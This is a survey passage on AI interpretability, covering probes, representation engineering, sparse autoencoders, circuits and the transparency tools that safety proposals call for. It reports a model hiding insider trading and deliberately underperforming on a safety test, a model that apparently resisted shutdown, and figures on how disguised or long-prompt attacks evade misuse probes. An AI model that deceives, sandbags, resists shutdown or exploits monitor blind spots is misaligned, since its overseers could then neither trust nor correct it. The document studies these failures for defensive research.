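A high score can arise by chance, because even a vector that separates two random sets of photographs may score far from 0.5. If the gradients for all the zebra photographs point in roughly the same direction, almost any vector will have a positive dot product with nearly all of them or nearly none. Kim and colleagues therefore learned each concept's vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random photographs each time. They kept a concept only if its average score differed significantly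 from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

A concept can pass this test without being important. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would pass. The score also counts only the direction of each effect, so 82 negligible increases give the same 0.82 as 82 large ones. Finally, all the runs use the same concept photographs. If every striped thing in them is an animal, the vector may partly represent "animal", and more runs with the same photographs wouldn't reveal this.

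Kim and colleagues checked the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks without captions to see how much each relied on the picture, and the concept scores closely matched the results. They also showed 50 crowd workers saliency maps for two of the networks. The workers correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more in only 52% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. This counts against saliency maps, but the study didn't test how well the workers understood concept scores.

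The most useful example was a network that graded eye disease from 0 to 4 and often gave patients with grade 1 a grade of 2. The concept scores showed that, for grade 1, the network gave weight to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight. She could be this specific because the scores used medical terms she knew, whereas a pixel map would not have named the sign. However, the scores covered aneurysms only because someone had thought to test for them.

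### Whether the probe has done the work itself

A probe can reach high accuracy by computing the property itself instead of finding it in the network's internal state. For example, the hallway network is small enough to serve as a probe. If it were attached directly to the two switches, it would detect perfectly whether exactly one is up, even though the switches themselves don't compute this.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe could achieve in this way. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew "adverb", it was an adverb in every sentence. The labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn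 them only by memorising words. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task and could memorise nearly all of the nonsense task, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not consistently help. A harder task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. There, the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons did slightly better on the nonsense version than on the real one.

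Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), and researchers had taken this to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words, and a probe that recognises "the" can label its part of speech with little grammatical information. Probes on a version of ELMo with untrained context layers still reached 96.3% accuracy.

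Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers. Hewitt and Liang compared them instead to craftspeople, because a probe's results depend on its own capacity to learn a task as well as on the representations it is given.

Other researchers objected to the way the control works. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one label in the control task. The ideal probe for the task is therefore a pure memoriser, and the task is nothing like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that extracts the property by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective one tested, although other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this discrepancy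 to the assumption that random labels can't be in the representation. Activations identify words, and each word has a fixed random label, so the label can be recovered from the activations.

The objection seems right, and it limits what selectivity can show. A low value means the probe could have got its result by recognising words. It doesn't show whether the probe did so, or whether the problem is in the probe or the layer.

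Researchers still use the measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as the standard check on probes. The better recent work uses controls that test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position still predicts the label. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

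### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that the network does not use. In the second hallway network, p is active when only switch a is up, and q is active when only switch b is up. A probe that computes p − q distinguishes these two cases, but the network's output, p + q, is the same in both, so the network never uses the difference.

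To test for use, one can delete the information and see whether the output changes. If w is the direction a probe reads, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

For the probe p − q, w is (1, −1). Deleting this direction changes the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) when only a is up, and from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) when only b is up. No probe can then distinguish the two cases, but the output is still 1 in both. Deleting the direction (1, 1) instead would turn the light off.

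In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Information about a property is usually spread across many directions, so they trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Any damage to the activations might lower BERT's accuracy, so for comparison they also deleted the same number of random directions. The results below are for words that BERT could see, which it predicted correctly 94% of the time before any deletion.

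| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

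Probes could detect phrase boundaries quite well, but deleting this information did not hurt BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues thought that BERT might use it in earlier layers and no longer need it by the last one. Deleting broad parts of speech gave the clearest positive result, lowering accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random deletion. When the researchers supplied the deleted labels separately and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered completely, which suggests that they had removed little else of importance.

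The result for grammatical dependency is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests, because deleting a random 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layers was almost as destructive. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was essentially uncorrelated with the damage from deletion. Six is a small sample, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily rely on a property that a probe can read.

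### Representation engineering

By 2023 safety researchers were applying similar tools to large language models. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) described their method as a "top-down approach to AI transparency", in contrast to mechanistic interpretability, which works up from neurons and circuits. They drew on a school of neuroscience that explains thought by activity across whole populations of neurons.

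To read a concept such as truthfulness, the researchers start with a set of statements, some true and some false. They ask the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in each, and record a layer's activations at the last token. They then subtract the activations for one statement from those for another, over many pairs, and find the direction along which the differences vary most (their first principal component), which they call the "reading vector". The dot product of this vector with a new activation is the model's score for truthfulness. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough, and the researchers need labels only to choose the layer and to decide which end of the direction means "true".

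They tested the vector on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. The standard method takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. A stronger baseline is to ask the model how truthful each answer is. The last column gives the range over three sets of examples.

| Model | Most probable answer | Asking the model | Reading vector |
|---|---|---|---|
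| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth and that many wrong answers are dishonest, because they contradict what the model internally takes to be true. The first conclusion has decent support, as three different sets of examples gave similar results. The second seems too strong. For the largest model, simply asking it closes most of the gap, so much of the gap may come from a scoring method that rewards familiar phrases.Having a direction that separates true answers from false ones also doesn't establish that the model has a belief, just as being able to read phrase boundaries from a network didn't show that the network used them.

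Representation engineering also includes control, now usually called steering. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes (R′ = R + v) strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens it. Researchers can also delete the direction with the formula used in amnesic probing. A single vector shifts the activations the same way for every input, so Zou and colleagues got better results by running each input under two opposite prompts and using the difference between the activations as the vector for that input. This needs extra computation for every answer, which a third version avoids by training a small add-on to the model's weights to produce the same shift.

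"Representation Engineering" lists four kinds of evidence about a direction: it correlates with the concept, changing it changes the behaviour, removing it damages the behaviour, and restoring it repairs the damage. The paper's experiments mainly provide the first two kinds, so they don't establish whether the model ordinarily relies on the direction.

Alain and Bengio's probes, Kim and colleagues' concept vectors and Elazar and colleagues' deletions had already treated a concept as a direction across many neurons. Zou and colleagues cite all three in their review of earlier work, yet wrote that the population view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe complain more broadly that newer research on language models, mainly from the mechanistic interpretability community, often reinvents methods that language researchers already had and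 then repeats the same debates. They trace steering vectors back to arithmetic on word vectors in the early 2010s, and argue that recent linear probes are open to the old criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) defends the distinction between representation engineering and probing on the grounds that representation engineering identifies high-level concepts by stimulating the network with contrasting pairs of inputs. The difference is small, since Kim and colleagues had contrasted striped photographs with random ones. Zou and colleagues added a procedure that needs few or no labels, a single framework for reading and steering, and a long list of safety topics to try it on, such as honesty and power-seeking.

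### Probes as lie detectors

Their contrast between honest and dishonest instructions soon became training data for a more demanding test. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained linear probes on simple cases, such as a model stating facts under instructions to be honest or to lie. They then tried the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations that looked very different from these. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety test.

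The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the situation. With the cut-off set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this insufficient for a robust defence. They could calculate a detection rate only for situations in which people could establish that the model was deceiving. The rate is unknown for situations in which people can't establish this, where a probe would be most valuable.

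### Probes in a deployed model

Detecting misuse is easier to test, because experts can label harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model check every request could double the cost of running the service. A probe adds almost nothing to that cost, because it reuses activations that the main model already computes.

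The simplest version applies a linear probe to every token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts because the other tokens dilute the score of a harmful passage. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 20 per token, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.1 and the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the length of the long prompts in the tests, the average is −0.998 and the probe misses it. The same kind of dilution caused the bracket circuit in the sparse code model to fail on long lists.

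Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average solves this problem, but a long harmless prompt then has many chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average within each window, and uses the highest average.

The table shows false alarms on harmless requests and missed attacks. The attention probe computes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with weights that depend on the activations. In the last row, Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the request from its text.

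| Classifier | False alarms: short coding requests | False alarms: long prompts | Misses: short attacks | Misses: long prompts | Misses: several turns | Misses: disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
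| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The averaged probe performs reasonably well on short attacks but misses nearly every attack in a long prompt, a failure that testing only on short attacks would not have revealed. The selected probe works on long prompts even though its training data contained none. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

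Disguised attacks are still a serious problem for the probes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt. The miss rates also depend on the cut-off, which the researchers set by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

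In a million short requests, 100 of them attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be genuine. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

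### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

A probe trained on raw activations must learn a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Sparse autoencoders provide features that have already been learned, many of which seem to match recognisable concepts. A probe that reads only a few of these features might be expected to need fewer examples and to rely less on coincidental patterns in the training data.

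Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They focused on conditions in which good features ought to help most: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Probes on sparse autoencoder features beat the usual simple classifiers on some datasets. In a fairer comparison, the researchers added these probes to the simple classifiers and picked whichever method did best on validation data. This gave no consistent gain over choosing among the simple classifiers alone. Sparse autoencoders also helped reveal mislabelled examples and accidental cues in the data, but simple methods could do this about as well.

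Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both kinds. No single autoencoder feature was adequate even for the training data. A probe on about 20 features worked on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the features should have had an advantage. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. As a result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others.

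In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues replied that these were the wrong tasks. A probe needs somebody to name the concept and label examples of it. Once those labels exist, there is little reason to expect an autoencoder's general-purpose dictionary to beat a direction fitted to them. An autoencoder needs no labels and may find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, could test for aneurysms only because doctors already used them in diagnosis.

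This is a good reason not to dismiss sparse autoencoders, and it identifies the main limitation of every method from Alain and Bengio's onwards. But sparse autoencoders should be compared with baselines on discovery as much as on detection. Finding the mislabelled examples in Kantamneni and colleagues' study was a small discovery task, and the simple methods did about as well there too.

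## From saliency maps to circuits: what mechanistic interpretability changed

Sparse autoencoders came out of a research programme that Chris Olah had begun years earlier, partly because saliency maps had damaged interpretability's reputation. Around 2018 he worked at Google Brain, where many colleagues distrusted the maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote his recollection of a senior colleague telling him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted a label that would persuade such people to reconsider. After starting an interpretability team at OpenAI, he used "mechanistic interpretability" for research into how a network's weights implement algorithms. The term became public through the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021.

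The goal of mechanistic interpretability predates the name. Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where he still called the work "transparency and interpretability". A compiler turns human-written source code into machine instructions, and Olah hoped to do something like the reverse with a neural network, recovering code that people could read. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He contrasted this with most interpretability research, which approximated what a network does in particular cases. LIME and gradient saliency both do this.

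### Features, circuits and universality

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the thread with three claims that they called speculative:

- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron, and typically responds to some property of the input that people can name.
- Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read algorithms from those weights.
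- Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

"Zoom In" gives the least evidence for its third claim, universality, which is that similar features and circuits form in different models. It reports curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers, and calls this evidence anecdotal. If universality is false, researchers will have to start again with each new model.

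Nobody had thought to look for one of the recurring features, neurons that respond when one side of their window contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. This often happens at the edge of an object photographed against a blurred background, so these neurons help to find boundaries. Researchers could not have found them with Network Dissection or concept vectors, because both methods need a named concept to start from.

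The circuit for dog heads was also more orderly than the researchers had expected. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than simply detecting any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. Neurons in a later layer respond to either direction. Because each pathway inhibits the other, the circuit tends to respond when exactly one of them is active.

Olah and colleagues wanted claims about circuits to be falsifiable, as claims in biology are. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing a weight. The drawback is that each claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

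### The case for curve detectors

The researchers chose curve detectors as their test case because sceptics accepted that networks detect edges but doubted most claims about more complex features. A curve detector in InceptionV1 receives signals from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the neuron's window. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by negative or near-zero weights. When they respond to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Short pieces of curve in the right places therefore increase the later neuron's response, and pieces that bend the wrong way reduce it.

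In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) compared this account with the neurons' behaviour. Images constructed to excite the neurons showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Drawings of curves excited them by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average picture, whatever the colour or brightness. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector's activation fell and the next orientation's detector became more active. In later layers, neurons for circles and spirals used the curve detectors' signals as expected.

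Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated a particular neuron. Nearly all the images that produced strong activations contained curves. But strong activations are very rare, and most of the images he classed as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. Weighted by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages. That is plausible, but it also conveniently explains away unfavourable data. They also acknowledged that barely visible changes to a drawing could alter the activation by several standard deviations.

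The most persuasive evidence came later, in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and its neurons responded to drawn curves in much the same way as those in InceptionV1. This shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to produce the behaviour, which pictures alone could not show. The other evidence is stronger for being varied. Curves might be confused with clocks in photographs, and drawings might be unlike anything in the training data, but such different tests are unlikely to all point to curves by mistake.

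### An induction head, step by step

Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. The best-known circuit they found completes repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers do this together.

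An attention head calculates a query for the current token and a key for each token so far. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that token. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of attention that goes to token j is

exp(q · kⱼ) / Σ exp(q · kᵢ)

where q is the query, the k's are the keys, and the sum runs over all the tokens so far. Consider the text "Maria Lopez signed the form and then Maria", with each word as one token.

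1. At "Lopez", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity forward. The activations at "Lopez" now also contain the information "the token before this was Maria".
2. At the second "Maria", a head in a later layer (the induction head) produces a query that matches any token preceded by "Maria".
3. The key at "Lopez" contains that information, so it matches. If its score is 6 and the other seven tokens score 0, "Lopez" receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 7), or about 98% of the attention.
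4. The induction head copies the identity of "Lopez" to the current position and raises the model's score for "Lopez" as the next token.

A saliency map of this prediction would probably mark "Lopez" and both occurrences of "Maria". The same map would fit a model that had memorised the name Maria Lopez in training, or one that repeats recent surnames. The circuit distinguishes these possibilities because its rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. It should work even on meaningless text, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving models a random sequence of tokens twice. The circuit also explains why ordinary one-layer models don't have induction heads, since the second head needs the output of the first. It also suggests a mistake to look for, because it will push the model towards "Lopez" even if the second Maria is a different person.

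Even a map of the induction head's own attention would show only that the head attends to "Lopez", not that this depends on what another head did earlier.

Olsson and colleagues then argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They studied 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and in-context learning improved sharply at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models they could also remove heads and measure the effect. For large models, they acknowledged, the evidence was only correlational. The circuit for exact repetition is therefore much better established than the claim that induction heads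 produce most in-context learning in large models.

### One neuron, several meanings

Many neurons are hard to analyze this way because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

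They found a clue to the cause in the same network. One layer contains a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the signal for cars is instead spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A layer with n neurons can fit only n directions at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The network can therefore represent more features than it has neurons, with little confusion as long as few are present at once.

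If that is right, the features are still there, but researchers need to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do so. Its input is the list of activations x at one place in a model. Its output is a reconstruction, x̂, of the same list. In between it calculates the strengths, z, of a much larger number of features. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model of brain recordings, gives the standard form:

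z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. (Another version drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features each time.)

Suppose a layer has two neurons. A dog produces activations in the direction (1, 0), a boat in the direction (0, 1) and a car in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both dogs and cars. If the activations are (3, 4), one perfect reconstruction is a dog at strength 3 plus a boat at strength 4, with a penalty of 7λ. Another is a car at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the car. That answer would be wrong if the picture showed a dog next to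 a boat, so the method assumes that such combinations are rare.

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported that automated labels fitted such features better than they fitted single neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

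A smaller result is at least as good a test of sparse autoencoders, because researchers had an independent reason to expect particular features and the method found them. Cammarata and colleagues had claimed that curve detectors together cover every orientation, but their charts showed gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found curve features that filled gaps between the known neurons.

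However, the reconstructions lose information that the model uses to make predictions. When OpenAI passed GPT-4's activations through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### A readable replacement for part of a model

A dictionary of features describes a model's state at one point without showing how the model gets from one state to the next. A transcoder is designed to show that step. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the output of a layer of ordinary neurons from that layer's input. It therefore imitates the layer's computation in a form that people can read as connections between features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features also get better interpretability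 scores than sparse autoencoder features.

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that used transcoders to build attribution graphs, which map how a model reaches a particular answer. In these transcoders, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

1. The researchers replace all the model's layers of ordinary neurons with the transcoder and give the result a prompt.
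2. They fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong, so the output is exactly the same as the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention patterns fixed, this is the first feature's activation times a single weight. If the activation is 3 and the weight is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5.
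4. They delete the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
5. They change features in the original model to test whether the graph predicts the effect.

In one example, researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The Dallas features also have a weaker direct connection to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model output "Sacramento". A saliency map could have marked "Dallas" and "capital", but not the intermediate step, because "Texas" does not appear in the prompt.

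The examples in the papers are the successes. The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Without the corrections, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original model on about 50% of prompts. In the finished graphs, the corrections make up the difference, and nobody can read them.

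Fixing the attention patterns also means that a graph can't explain why a head attends to a particular token. For the text about Maria Lopez, a graph could show information moving from "Lopez" to the end of the text, but it would leave out the most important part of the circuit, the matching step that makes the induction head attend to "Lopez".

Like TREPAN's trees, an attribution graph may reach the right answer by a different route from the original model, but Anthropic's researchers tested their hypotheses on the model itself. The Sacramento result is therefore good evidence for the step through Texas, however imperfect the transcoder is, but not much evidence about the parts of the graph that nobody tested.

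### Features from networks that had learned nothing

Saliency maps had lost much of their credibility when some of them looked the same for trained and random networks. In 2025, Heap and colleagues tried a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, the features received automated interpretability scores similar to those of features from the trained models, and the reconstructions were often about as accurate.

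An autoencoder can recover a feature for the word "Tuesday" from a random network, because the network still gives every token its own pattern of activations and passes traces of that pattern through its layers. The label "the word Tuesday" will then predict the feature's activations very well. Hewitt and Liang had found the same problem with probes, which could do well just by recognising words.

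Bricken and colleagues had already tested their small model with random weights in 2023. Most of the features they could interpret responded to a single token, and they couldn't make sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure. Heap and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since an average score doesn't show whether a feature represents a word or an idea. Heap and colleagues recommended measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing scores with those from random networks. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), which attributes the problem to the scores and seems the fairer reading.

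A defender of sparse autoencoders could also point to experiments in which changing a feature changes what the model writes. A random network produces gibberish, so it can't serve as a baseline for this test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Either the features' directions or the rules for when they are active stay at or near random values, and training adjusts the rest.

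| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The paper also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features.

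These results are harder to dismiss than Heap and colleagues', because they include a causal test. They show that good scores on these tests are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses. The same doubt applies to the reported advantage of transcoders, which is also based on automated scores. The results don't show that features are arbitrary, because the partly random autoencoders did receive some training. More specific tests can still give reason to trust individual features, as they did for the missing curve detectors.

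### The practical turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority after simple probes outperformed them. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now preferred to start from a specific safety problem, measure progress on a proxy task, and try the simplest method first.

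For example, the team investigated a model that appeared to resist being shut down. They read its written reasoning and experimented with its instructions, and did not need to examine its activations to explain the behavior. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. The model had apparently been confused about what its users wanted.

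A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had led the work on weight-sparse transformers, published a defence of the ambitious goal. He argued that people who understand why a system works can rule out explanations that merely fit the observed behaviour, much as a programmer does when tracing a bug to its cause. He expected this understanding to carry over to future systems better than techniques that happen to work on current ones. He also thought the field was making measurable progress, since researchers were finding smaller circuits and testing them more strictly.

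The practical approach has the better record so far, but mostly on problems where people can already tell whether a method has worked. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could not estimate how often their probe would miss deception that people cannot recognise. Gao's argument is strongest for such cases, where there are no labels to test a method against. But nobody has yet reverse-engineered a large model well enough to settle one, so his argument is still mainly a reason to continue the research.

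In July 2026, Anthropic published work on verbalizable representations, which are internal states of large models that can be put into words. A sentence is much easier to read than a graph with hundreds of features, but it is also easier to believe without checking. Researchers therefore need the same test that Anthropic applied to the Texas features, which is to change the state and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the words imply.

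### What was new

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. The accounts of curve detectors and induction heads come close to this standard. An unlabelled dictionary of features does not, and neither does a saliency map, which leaves out the steps between input and output.

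Causal experiments were not new. Bau and colleagues removed neurons, Elazar and colleagues deleted directions, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace activation patching to two groups of language researchers working in 2020, outside the mechanistic interpretability community. The Circuits researchers added the attempt to explain a whole sequence of internal steps, using the weights as evidence for each one. Earlier methods mostly used weights to calculate something else, such as a gradient.

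Mechanistic interpretability took most of its tools from earlier transparency research. The case for curve detectors began with feature visualisation and top-activating examples. Sparse autoencoders treat a concept as a direction, as Kim and colleagues did, and depend on labels that people or models write after looking at examples. Attribution graphs combine a surrogate model with a score that multiplies an activation by a gradient, and researchers who build these graphs have had to deal with the weaknesses of both.

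## What safety proposals asked of transparency tools, and how the tools performed

Safety researchers mostly wanted an assurance that a whole model would never do something catastrophic, which an account of one circuit can't give. From 2022, several groups measured how close the tools came to this by hiding faults in models and asking people or other models to find them.

### Ruling out catastrophic failures

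Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that good average performance isn't enough for a powerful AI system, because one bad failure might do irreversible damage. He described three families of techniques for preventing such failures. In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and developers train the model on those inputs. In verification, developers try to prove that no such input exists. With transparency tools, they look inside the model for signs of when it would fail.

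Adversarial training can't find every failure. Christiano supposed that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so the 10th takes 17 minutes, the 20th takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years. Developers would probably give up soon after the 20th, but a widely used system would receive far more inputs than they had tried. Verification requires an exact definition of catastrophe, which nobody can write. Christiano suggested replacing the definition with a slow, trusted model of a human overseer. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, thought this would take a lot of computation, because most verification methods use the definition constantly.

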